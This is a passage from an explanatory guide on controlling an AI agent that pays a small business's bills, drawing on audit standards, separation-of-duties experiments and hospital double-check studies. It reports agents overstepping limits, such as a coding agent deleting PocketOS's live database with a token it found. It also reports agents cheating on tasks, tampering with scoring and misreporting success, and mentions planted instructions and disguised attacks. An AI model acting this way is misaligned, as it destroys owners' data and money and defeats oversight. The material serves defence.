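Accountants in solo practice also have to check their own work. AICPA & CIMA, which represents accountants, suggests that they use checklists or automated alerts and consult an independent colleague on key judgments. It says a sole reviewer of tax returns should document the review process and log the issues they resolve. The organization describes this as "fewer formal procedures but equal responsibility".

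New standards gave accounting firms until December 15, 2025 to design and implement a system for managing the quality of their work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that many small firms and sole practitioners were unsure how to monitor that system, including how often to test it and how much documentation is enough. If accountants struggle with this, a joiner is unlikely to keep up a complicated procedure for long.

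### Close oversight and the power to override

Auditors have long seen both benefits and risks in an owner who runs everything. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards that auditors use in many countries. In its standard for audits of less complex entities, the board accepts that requiring the manager's authorization can sometimes compensate for otherwise deficient controls and reduce employee fraud. But it calls domination by a single person a potential deficiency, because that person can override the controls. It tells auditors to treat override as a significant risk in every audit, whatever they think of the manager.

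ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, likewise says an owner-manager's close supervision can be a strong control, but it asks auditors to pay particular attention to management override. Van Nieuw Amerongen (2025) describes this tension as a dilemma for auditors in *LCE auditor's management override-oversight dilemma*.

An owner's close supervision and an owner's power to override controls mostly affect different risks. An owner who checks every invoice may catch a dishonest bookkeeper, but may also deceive a lender by telling the bookkeeper to record next year's sales this year. An auditor has to worry about both risks because outsiders rely on the accounts. An owner concerned mainly with their own losses will care more about the benefits of close supervision, but override can still hurt them, for instance if they hurriedly lift a payment limit after receiving a convincing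 email that a supplier needs money today.

Delegating to an agent can weaken an owner's oversight without reducing the owner's power to override any control. COSO attributes the strength of a dominant leader to knowledge. Someone who knows the operations and contracts in depth knows what to expect in a report and can follow up on anything odd. An owner who priced a staircase and ordered the timber for it will notice that $8,400 is too much. After a year in which the agent has done the ordering and paying, the owner may no longer notice, and should not count on the benefit that auditors see in close involvement.

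An owner could also adopt a rule from the auditing standard. For the controls that matter to the audit, the IAASB requires auditors to do more than ask whether a control exists. They might, for example, follow a transaction through the system. Asking the agent whether it compares invoices with delivery notes is a poor test, because Ozer and Nti found that an agent that cuts corners often fails to report it clearly. It would be better to take one paid invoice and look for its delivery note.

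### Where the rules require an outsider

FINRA lets sole proprietors supervise their own sales, but they must find someone else to test their programs for detecting money laundering. Brokers must have these programs and have them tested independently. FINRA's *3310. Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Program* bars three groups from doing the test: anyone who performs the work being tested, the anti-money-laundering compliance officer, and anyone who reports to either.

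FINRA used to have an exception that let some smaller brokers use their own employees as testers, provided the results went to someone senior to the compliance officer. American Banker reported that FINRA came to believe the exception violated federal law, and the SEC approved removing it. Some small firms then needed to hire more staff or an outside tester, and many complained about the cost.

FINRA enforces the requirement for independent testing even against small lapses. Brentwood Capital Advisors, a Nashville firm, had its own compliance officer do the 2019 test, and FINRA did not accept it as independent. The firm paid $45,000 for this and other failures. In a separate case, FINRA fined MCAP $15,000 because it did no tests in 2021 or 2022, and its 2023 and 2024 tests examined the program as it had been about three years earlier, so they could not account for later changes.

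The SEC is similarly strict with investment advisers who have custody of clients' assets. Custody includes the power to withdraw a client's money, even if a bank holds it, and an agent with access to the joinery's account has the same power. The SEC tightened its custody rule in 2009, after Bernard Madoff's fraud, in which his own firm produced the false statements that clients relied on. The rule generally requires an independent accountant to verify clients' assets in a surprise examination once a year, at an irregular time. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. Advisers who have custody only because they can deduct their fees are exempt from the surprise examination.

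Lawyers also hold other people's money, such as the deposit on a house, in trust accounts separate from their own. A solo lawyer may receive the money, pay it out and keep the records. In New Jersey, every practicing lawyer must keep a trust account and is subject to random audit, even without a complaint or suspicion, according to the New Jersey State Bar Association's *Surviving a Random Audit in 2025*.

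The New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics publishes results for both these audits and a separate program, under which banks report overdrafts on lawyers' trust accounts:

| Program in 2024 | Cases examined or reported | Lawyers disciplined | Cases per lawyer disciplined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of law firms | 744 | 16, of whom three were disbarred | About 47 |
| Reports of overdrafts | 184 | 14 | About 13 |

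The last column is a rough guide, because discipline takes time and some of the lawyers may have been identified in an earlier year. It also leaves out any problems that auditors found and lawyers corrected without being disciplined, and any thefts deterred by the prospect of an audit.

Overdraft reports understandably lead to discipline more often than random audits, since a trust account should never be short of money. But a lawyer who steals from an account full of other clients' deposits may not overdraw it for years. A random audit can find that theft earlier, though it also means examining many lawyers who have done nothing seriously wrong. The joinery's owner could copy both methods by having the bank send low-balance alerts to a phone the agent cannot access, and by occasionally checking a few payments picked at random.

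### Where the comparison with an agent fails

All these regimes leave responsibility with the person in charge, whatever help that person uses. They also rely on an outsider, such as an examiner or auditor, who may later review what the person did. The joinery has no equivalent, because a tax inspector or lender may look at its books but won't check whether the owner compared the invoices with the delivery notes. The owner can still write down a procedure, keep the marked pages and pay someone to read them, but if nobody reads them, the record is useful mainly as a reminder.

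The owner is in one respect better placed than a broker like Logan, because a broker who earns a commission has a reason to approve their own sale, while an owner gains nothing by approving a false invoice. If the agent misreads $4,800 as $48,000, the owner is a second party and can judge the mistake independently. But if the owner's instructions contain the wrong price, the owner is reviewing their own work, as Logan was. GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, does not rely on this distinction and does not let the person who asked its agent for a change supply the required approval.

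Written records are also weaker evidence when an agent can produce them. A customer's initials on Logan's list of expenses would at least have shown that the customer had received it. An agent can fill in a checklist for 25 invoices in seconds without comparing any of them with a delivery note. A delivery note signed by the driver, or a payment record straight from the bank, is more convincing because the agent did not write it.

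The biggest difference, as with dishonest bookkeepers, is speed. Logan's 25 sales took a year, and even an annual surprise examination can limit the damage at that pace, but an agent works too fast for that. An owner therefore needs stricter limits on what the agent can do before anyone checks its work than these regimes place on brokers and lawyers.

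## Dividing the duties and limiting what the agent can do

An owner with no staff can divide duties with the agent by choosing which ones the agent's login can carry out. The owner first lists the agent's tasks and marks who holds each of the four duties, then finds the conflicts and removes them by reassigning access. For the conflicts that remain, the owner can limit how much money the agent can send, to whom, and how quickly.

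### Listing the tasks and finding the conflicts

An invented online shop has one owner, one agent and no staff. The shop makes 300 payments a month to suppliers and couriers, averaging $150 each, for a total of $45,000 a month or about $1,500 a day. The owner has given the agent the passwords to the mailbox, the bank account and the accounting software, and reads the agent's summary once a month.

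The list should cover everything the agent can do, which is usually more than the owner has asked it to do. The Washington State Auditor applies the same test to employees, counting every task they have access to, even if it is not part of their job. The shop's agent can raise the bank's payment limit because it logs in as the owner, even though nobody has asked it to do so.

| Task | Duty | Before | After |
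|---|---|---|---|
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Authorization | Agent | Owner only |
| Approve an invoice | Authorization | Agent | Agent up to $500, if the invoice matches an order; owner above that |
| Move money out of the main bank account | Custody | Agent | Owner only; the agent has read-only access |
| Pay suppliers from a separate payments account | Custody | No such account | Agent, to listed suppliers only, up to $2,000 a day |
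| Enter payments in the ledger | Recording | Agent | Agent |
| Compare the ledger with the bank statement | Reconciliation | Agent | Owner, with a statement straight from the bank |
| Change limits, logins or permissions | Authorization | Agent, though nobody asked it to | Owner only |

Before the change, the agent holds all four duties, so every pair conflicts. The worst combination, as in the joinery, is adding suppliers, paying them and reconciling the account. If the owner adds suppliers instead, the agent can no longer pay a new supplier unless the owner has added it. This takes the owner little time, since a shop like this might add three or four suppliers a month.

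One serious conflict remains in the last column, because the agent still both approves and pays invoices of up to $500. The Washington State Auditor strongly advises against letting the same person process and authorize payments. The owner could remove the conflict by approving every payment, but would then have ten to approve each day and might soon stop reading them, like the New Zealand employer who signed Pamela's lists. It is probably better to leave the conflict in place and limit how much money the owner can lose from it.

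The result resembles the handbook's plan for an accounting department with one clerk. The clerk processes invoices and prepares checks, while an overseer approves the invoices, signs the checks and looks at the bank account directly. The Alaska Department of Commerce's *Segregation of Duties in a Small Office* has a similar plan for two people, in which the clerk writes the checks and the director signs them. The clerk also reconciles the bank statements, and the director only reviews the reconciliation. The shop's owner should reconcile the statements personally, because an agent may force the books to balance.

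### Moving the access

The table has no effect until each login's permissions match it, so the owner starts by creating a separate login for the agent at the bank and in the accounting software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends giving every agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. With a separate login, the owner can restrict the agent without restricting their own access, and the bank's records show which payments the agent made.

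The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An organization gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it sets the agent up. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name.

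Once the new login exists, the owner should change their own passwords and delete any saved on the computer the agent uses, so that the agent can't keep using the old login. Banks and software companies often email password resets and security alerts. If the agent manages the mailbox that receives them, it could open a reset link and log in as the owner again, so these messages should go to an address the agent can't read.

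The shop's agent needs only read-only access to the main account, because it has to keep the ledger up to date but doesn't need to move money there. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs and no power to change their own privileges, and that people decide which actions require approval. The $500 threshold therefore belongs in the payment software's settings, under the owner's login, rather than in a file the agent can edit.

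Some software has only one level of access, which the Washington State Auditor calls "all or nothing". If the shop's bank works this way, the agent can prepare the payments and the owner can send them. The handbook also recommends reviewing everyone's access at least once a year, and whenever the software or someone's job changes. An owner may give an agent a new task every week, so a yearly review is probably not often enough. It is easier to remove extra access as soon as the task that needed it is finished.

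The six agencies would be stricter than the shop's owner. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and sending money from a bank account doesn't seem to qualify. Their advice is mainly for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, where a failure may cost far more than $2,000. But an owner who is unsure should let the agent prepare payments but not send them for the first few months, in line with the agencies' advice to increase an agent's autonomy in stages.

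### Why an instruction is not a limit

It would be much easier to write "never pay more than $2,000 a day" in the agent's instructions. The agent would probably comply on most days, as agents did with a clear instruction in Ozer and Nti's follow-up experiment.

But the model reads that instruction along with the invoices and emails, which may contain mistakes or planted instructions. A limit at the bank applies after the model has produced the payment request, so the bank refuses a request for $2,400 whatever the invoice contains.

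*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software from Amazon that relies on this difference. A program holds a token for each action it may take, such as changing files in one folder, and cannot act without the right token. Planted text can change what the model requests but not which tokens it holds.

A trading bot called Lobstar Wilde had no limit on how much it could send. According to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), an OpenAI employee gave the bot $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, it was supposed to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it held. Finder puts the transfer at about $250,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it at $441,000. If the bot had paid tips from a wallet containing $100, it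 would have lost only $100. The stockbroker Robinhood now limits customers' trading agents in a similar way, by giving them a separate account that the customer funds.

Adding instructions after each mistake can also cause new mistakes. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, argues that changing one part of a long prompt often breaks the agent's behavior somewhere else. Song offers a method for managing agents and did not test this claim experimentally. Still, an owner who adds a rule every week has no easy way to know whether last month's rules still work.

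The agent still needs instructions for matters a bank can't check, such as whether sixty rolls of packing tape is a sensible order. But the control for anything the owner can't allow to happen even once should be somewhere the agent's text cannot affect.

### An experiment with separate roles

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how much it helps to separate duties outside the model. Jing, an independent researcher, built a system with four roles for agents that run commands and change files on a computer:

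- The planner, which is the agent, proposes an action.
- The gate compares the action with fixed rules and then allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- The executor carries out only what the gate has approved.
- The auditor reviews the records afterwards.

The agent can't edit the rules or the records. In the online shop, the agent is the planner, the bank's limits are the gate, the bank's payment system is the executor, and the owner, who checks the bank statement, is the auditor.

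Jing wrote 313 test cases and tried them on eight designs, from one with no checks to the complete system. The cases included 54 harmless tasks, openly dangerous operations, dangerous operations in disguise, tampering with approvals, and deliberate faults such as a missing rule file. The main result is the share of 117 disguised attacks that got through. Four of the eight designs show the pattern:

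| Design | Attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate with fixed rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is a restriction by the operating system on which files a program can change. It works without any information about approvals or roles, yet it accounts for much of the improvement. Without any checks, 115 of the 117 attacks succeeded. The fixed rules stopped 64 of these, the rest of the four-role system stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. This suggests that an owner may benefit more from a simple limit in the underlying system, such as the bank's refusal to pay anyone not on the list, than from an elaborate approval process.

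The sandbox also caused all the wrong refusals. It blocked six of the 54 harmless tasks, mostly because the gate had approved changes outside the smaller area that the sandbox allowed. The shop would have the same problem if the accounting software allowed $2,500 a day and the bank allowed $2,000, because some invoices would show as approved but remain unpaid. The owner can avoid most of this by setting both limits to the same amount.

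#### Models told to ask first

In a separate test with no gate or sandbox, Jing instructed three AI models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. The models permitted 349 of 447 dangerous operations (78.1%).

The 78.1% failure rate would have been lower with an attentive owner. Jing's headline results treat a request for approval as if it had been granted, because an agent working alone may grant its own request. That is fair when nobody is watching the agent, but harsh when its owner answers requests, since the instruction required the agent to ask.

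The models were also inconsistent. Jing used the setting that should make their answers vary least, but a model's five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. An owner who sees an instruction work in one test therefore has little evidence that it will work the next time. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same request, and checking it costs almost nothing, whereas the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

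#### How far to trust the numbers

Jing designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran the tests, all on one Windows computer, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests. The 7.7% also comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) did something they should not have. The close match is largely luck, because the simulation had predicted a different five attacks.

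The evidence for the sandbox is stronger. Jing ran 88 attacks with the real sandbox on and then off. Turning it off allowed 45 previously blocked attacks to succeed, and no attack changed from successful to blocked. In an early attempt without the sandbox, two attacks reached Jing's live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

The 7.7% figure also doesn't measure an owner's chance of losing money, because every test began with an action the agent had already proposed. The experiment therefore cannot show how often an ordinary agent proposes something dangerous. Paying invoices is also a different job from changing files. The order of the results is more useful to an owner than the exact percentages: instructions alone did worst, fixed rules helped a great deal, and a restriction in the underlying system helped further.

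The tests exposed four mistakes Jing had made in the system and had not found by reviewing the design. One made the system refuse certain requests whether or not they were safe, so the fault looked like added strictness.

The shop's owner can test the limits in a few minutes by telling the agent to send $1 to the owner's personal account, which is not on the list of suppliers. The bank should refuse this payment, then allow an ordinary one to a supplier. The test is worth repeating whenever the bank or the software changes.

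### Approving one exact payment, once

Whoever approves a payment needs to know that the agent will make that payment and no other. Jing's first version didn't guarantee this, because the gate approved a description of the action, and the agent could change the file containing the commands before the executor ran it. Jing tested seven such changes using a decoy file, and two of them deleted the decoy.

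The solution was to tie the approval to the exact contents of the file. The gate computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. The executor computes the hash again just before running the file and stops if the two differ. After this fix, none of the seven changed files ran. Across all cases of approval tampering, the executor's check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

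Jing also found that an agent could reuse an old approval. One version of the system blocked only 77.8% of these attempts. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%.

Both faults could cost the shop money even without bad intent. Suppose the owner approves $900 for the packaging supplier. If the approval covers only the supplier's name, the agent could misread a later email and change the amount to $9,000. If the approval stays valid after use, the agent might see an error message from the bank, assume the payment failed and send another $900.

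The owner should therefore approve a specific account number, amount and invoice, and any change to these should cancel the approval. Eisenach and colleagues apply the same rule to files that an agent can edit but only a person can approve. The approval is a hash of what the person read, so any later edit invalidates it. A bank that requires a second approver can apply a similar rule to payments. An "always allow" button does the opposite, because it approves actions that nobody has seen yet.

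The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In Jing's design, an unanswered request expires and counts as a refusal. If the shop's owner is on a plane when the agent asks to pay a $3,000 invoice, the supplier may have to wait a day, but that is usually better than letting the agent pay without approval.

### The most the agent can lose

Exposure is the most that can be lost before someone notices. For an agent that makes payments, the owner can calculate it from three numbers:

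Exposure = daily cap × days until someone looks, up to the account balance

With a cap of $2,000 a day, the shop's exposure depends mostly on how often the owner checks. The last column of the table applies if the agent pays from a separate account in which the owner has put $12,000.

| Owner looks | Exposure with a large balance | Exposure with $12,000 in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | $2,000 | $2,000 |
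| Every week | $14,000 | $12,000 |
| Every 30 days | $60,000 | $12,000 |

The Washington State Auditor recommends a separate account of this kind, called a clearing account, for both payroll and supplier payments. The shop needs about $10,500 a week, so the owner could top the balance up to $12,000 every Monday. If the owner forgets to check the account for a month, it runs out of money and the payments stop. An automatic transfer from the main account would remove this protection, and the exposure could rise to $60,000 again.

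"Looks" means a check that would find the problem, so an owner who glances at the total each evening but reads the individual payments once a month should use 30 days in the formula.

The shop pays $1,500 on an average day, so a $2,000 cap leaves some room for busier days. If the bank sends payments only on weekdays, the average rises to about $2,100 and the same cap would block ordinary bills. The owner can look up the busiest days of the last few months and either set the cap a little above them or spread out the due dates. If the cap were very low, the owner would have to raise it constantly and might do so out of habit for a false invoice.

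A thief could take the full $2,000 a day only if the agent stopped paying the shop's real bills, and suppliers would soon complain. To stay hidden, the thief would have to leave enough money to pay them and could take only $500 on an average day. That would still add up to $15,000 in 30 days.

A limit of $500 per payment helps catch single large errors. If the agent reads $150.00 as $15,000, the payment goes to the owner for approval, and the owner will probably notice. The limit doesn't reduce the exposure, because four payments of $500 also come to $2,000.

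The list of suppliers doesn't change the exposure either, but it affects who receives the money. If the agent can pay only suppliers on the list, a duplicate payment goes to a company the shop deals with regularly, which can return it or deduct it from the next bill. A payment to a criminal's account is much harder to recover. The list's protection depends on how well the owner checks each new name or changed account number before entering it. The owner should call the supplier on a number from an earlier order, since a number in the email requesting the change may belong to a fraudster.

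Some losses fall outside the formula. The agent might order stock on credit and leave the shop owing more than the account balance. It might refund customers through the card processor, so the money never passes through the payments account. An overdraft adds to the balance the agent can spend. Each of these needs its own limit unless the owner removes the agent's access to it.

### Delays, backups and the PocketOS deletion

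Delaying every payment by 48 hours lets an owner who checks the list each day cancel a wrong payment before any money leaves. The agent only has to schedule each bill two days earlier. The delay helps much less if the owner checks once a week, because most wrong payments will have gone out by then.

Delays are most useful before actions that nobody can undo. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not reverse. Eisenach and colleagues let agents act freely if the software can undo the action or has limited its reach in advance, and send other actions for review. The shop's owner could let the agent draft replies to customers or reorganize product photos without asking, as long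 as older versions remain available, but require approval for deleting customer records.

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows how several of these limits work together. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The day after the deletion, its founder described what had happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). An employee of its hosting company, Railway, later gave Railway's account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

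On April 24, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working on PocketOS's test system. It found a token, a password that programs use, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, apparently to fix the login problem. The volume held the live database, and according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. On Railway's website, deleting a volume started a 48-hour waiting period during which the customer could change their mind. But the agent sent its command through Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately.

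PocketOS had written safety rules. After the deletion, the agent quoted one that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, and the agent had used a different tool to delete the volume, but a careful person would have seen that the rule's purpose still applied. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, since it gave one only after Crane asked, but the rule didn't prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

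The backups PocketOS relied on were on the same volume and were deleted with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had other backups at a separate site and had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

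| Limit | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Written rules | PocketOS had them, and they failed |
| No live token where the agent could find it | Stopped the deletion |
| A narrower token | Perhaps nothing |
| A 48-hour delay on every deletion | Let Crane undo it |
| A recent backup under a separate login | Let Crane restore the data without waiting for Railway |

Keeping the token away from the agent would have stopped the deletion. The agent was working on a test system and did not need a password to the live one. A narrower token might not have stopped it. Abdelwahab points out that Railway offered some, but The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* explains that even the narrowest could do anything within one environment, such as the live system. A token for managing the live system's web addresses could therefore still have deleted its data. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions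 by other programs too, so a customer can now undo this kind of mistake.

For the online shop, the equivalent is a nightly copy of the ledger and the orders, kept in storage that the agent has no login for. If the agent deletes everything, the owner loses at most a day's work. The owner should also keep older copies, because if the agent enters wrong figures for three weeks before anyone notices, last night's copy will contain them too. The oldest copy should predate the owner's last proper check.

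## How an owner can check work that the owner delegated

The shop's limits cap how much the agent can send, but they all allow a $400 payment to a listed supplier even if the goods never arrived. Someone has to compare the payment with the order and the delivery. The owner can do this before the payment, when the agent requests approval, or afterwards, when reviewing the bank's record.

Approving payments in advance can prevent a loss, but the owner sees only the payments the agent asks about, usually as the agent describes them. A later review cannot stop a payment, but it covers payments the agent never mentioned, and the owner can use records that the agent did not create or change.

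Suppose the owner has to approve every payment above $500. Of the shop's 300 monthly payments, 15 are above that limit, and they average $900.

| Fault | Approval before payment | Review of the bank statement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads $160 as $1,600 | Catches it, if the owner opens the invoice | Catches it, but the money has gone |
| The agent pays the same bill twice | Often misses it, because each request looks right | Catches it, because both payments appear |
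| The agent pays without asking | Misses it | Catches it |
| The agent never pays a bill | Misses it, because there is no request | Misses it, unless the supplier's own statement is at hand |
| The owner's instruction contains a wrong price | Misses it, unless the owner opens the contract | Misses it, unless the owner opens the contract |

The last row describes the weak point of a one-person business. As with the misremembered timber price, an owner who believes the wrong figure will accept it both in the agent's request and on the bank statement. The owner needs to check the agent's standing instructions against the actual contracts and price lists, preferably on a different day from writing the instructions.

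### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use AI agents probably have more experience approving requests than anyone else. The AI company Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

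Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

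An owner might do better, because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, so part of the decline may reflect differences between testers. Anthropic was also arguing for automatic approval by another model, which it sells. Still, an owner who caught dangerous requests three times as often as the average tester would approve well over half of them.

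People also switch permission requests off, so an owner who sets up too many may end up disabling them all. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. Like an owner approving an agent's work, the second nurse is a busy person who checks routine work and expects to find nothing wrong.

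Hospitals ask for a colleague to do the check because people are bad at finding their own errors. Patient Safety Solutions, a hospital safety website, attributes this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. A nurse who has misread a label may well misread it the same way a minute later.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

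The observers distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking the second nurse to confirm that the dose is five milligrams.

Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
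|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. For another 1,577 doses, the policy let the nurses decide whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. Among these 1,577 doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check, a statistically significant difference.

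The ranges for the two groups overlap, and nurses who ask for extra checks may be more careful in other ways too, so the study doesn't establish that people check better when they choose to. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did only 36 of them where the policy applied. The compulsory double-checks were nearly always primed. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, for no clear benefit.

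In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 earlier studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three as good quality. Of these, one found a significant reduction in errors, one found no significant association, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks.

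The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (2019) disputed this reading in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, pointing out that all seven studies that compared error rates found fewer errors with a double-check. The two sides differ partly over one simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. A third of the nurses who double-checked noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who did not. The review counted the simulation as showing no association because, with so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The institute counted it in favor of double-checking.

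Both sides want better studies, and neither defends checking everything. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices argues that a few independent checks at the most dangerous points will work better than many checks, and that hospitals should first consider barriers such as computer alerts that block an action. This advice rests more on expert judgment than on measured results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and likewise recommend requiring double-checks only in riskier situations. They found that nurses skip checks when they are busy or interrupted, or when the risk seems low.

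Most requests from an agent include the answer, as in "Pay the packaging supplier $900, matches the order." Seeing the answer first can prime the owner to agree with it. To check independently, the owner should work out what the shop owes from the order and the delivery note before looking at the agent's figure. The hospital studies involved two people, so they are only a rough guide to how well this works for one owner and an agent.

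### Asking less often about more important things

Reducing the number of requests doesn't help much by itself. Suppose the owner approved all 300 payments and noticed 5% of the faulty ones, as the testers did late in their sessions. If the owner approved only the 15 large payments, they might notice 17% of the faulty ones among them, which was the testers' early rate. But those 15 payments total $13,500, or 30% of the month's $45,000. If large and small payments are equally likely to be wrong, the owner would catch about 5% of the money in faulty payments either way.

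Approving fewer payments gives the owner time to check each one properly. At three minutes each, 300 careful approvals would take 15 hours a month, while 15 would take 45 minutes. If the owner compared documents in that time and caught 80% of the faults in those 15 payments, that would cover 24% of the money at risk. The smaller payments would be checked only in the later review.

An owner should approve deletions and other actions that nobody can undo, as well as messages that commit the business to something, whatever their size. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai, who lets an agent write all his code without asking him. But when the agent reviews a colleague's proposed change on his behalf, Kai checks each review himself. The shop's owner could likewise read every letter to the tax office before it goes out.

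Grouping requests may also help. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The shop's agent could send one list every Monday of the three or four large bills due that week, with the invoice and order attached to each. Without those documents, the list would be no better than the ones Pamela's employer signed.

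An owner can check their own attention by counting how often they refuse or query a request. If the owner has approved the last 100 requests without refusing or querying one, either the agent is very reliable or the owner has stopped reading the requests. Opening the documents for ten of those requests should help show which.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

The agent's summary is the easiest thing for the owner to read after the payments have gone out, but it is weak evidence that the agent did the work. An agent that skipped the work may write much the same summary as one that did it.

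Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model went through 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the work, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The rates for six of the 20 models show how far apart they are:

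| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Anyone who looked only at the free space would have thought the job had gone well.

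Small differences in the table may not mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tasks were not bookkeeping, so an owner can't assume that 4% of invoices will go wrong. But the gap between 4% and 50% is large enough to matter when choosing a model.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on computer security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The problem is less common in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. If the shop's agent did this in 2% of its weekly reports, the owner would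 get about one false report a year.

A report that the accounts agree should reassure the owner only a little. If the agent skips the monthly reconciliation 4% of the time and admits it in 30% of those cases, the owner would receive 960 honest reports that the accounts agree and 28 false ones over 1,000 months. The 30% is roughly the rate at which Ozer and Nti's cheating agents clearly explained the conflict they had found. After reading such a report, the owner should still put the chance of a skipped reconciliation at about 3%, down from 4%. If the agent skips the work half the time, the report lowers the chance from 50% to 41%.

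### Why balanced books are weak evidence

An owner who compares the ledger with the bank statement can confirm that the ledger accounts for the money that moved, but not that the entries are true. If the agent pays $400 for goods that never arrived and records the payment as packaging, the ledger will still match the statement.

An agent can also make the books balance by inventing an entry. Suppose the ledger shows $11,460 in the payments account and the bank shows $11,310. The agent may have forgotten to record a $150 payment, or someone may have taken the money. If the agent enters $150 under "office supplies" without finding out which happened, the balances will match and the owner will no longer see a discrepancy to investigate.

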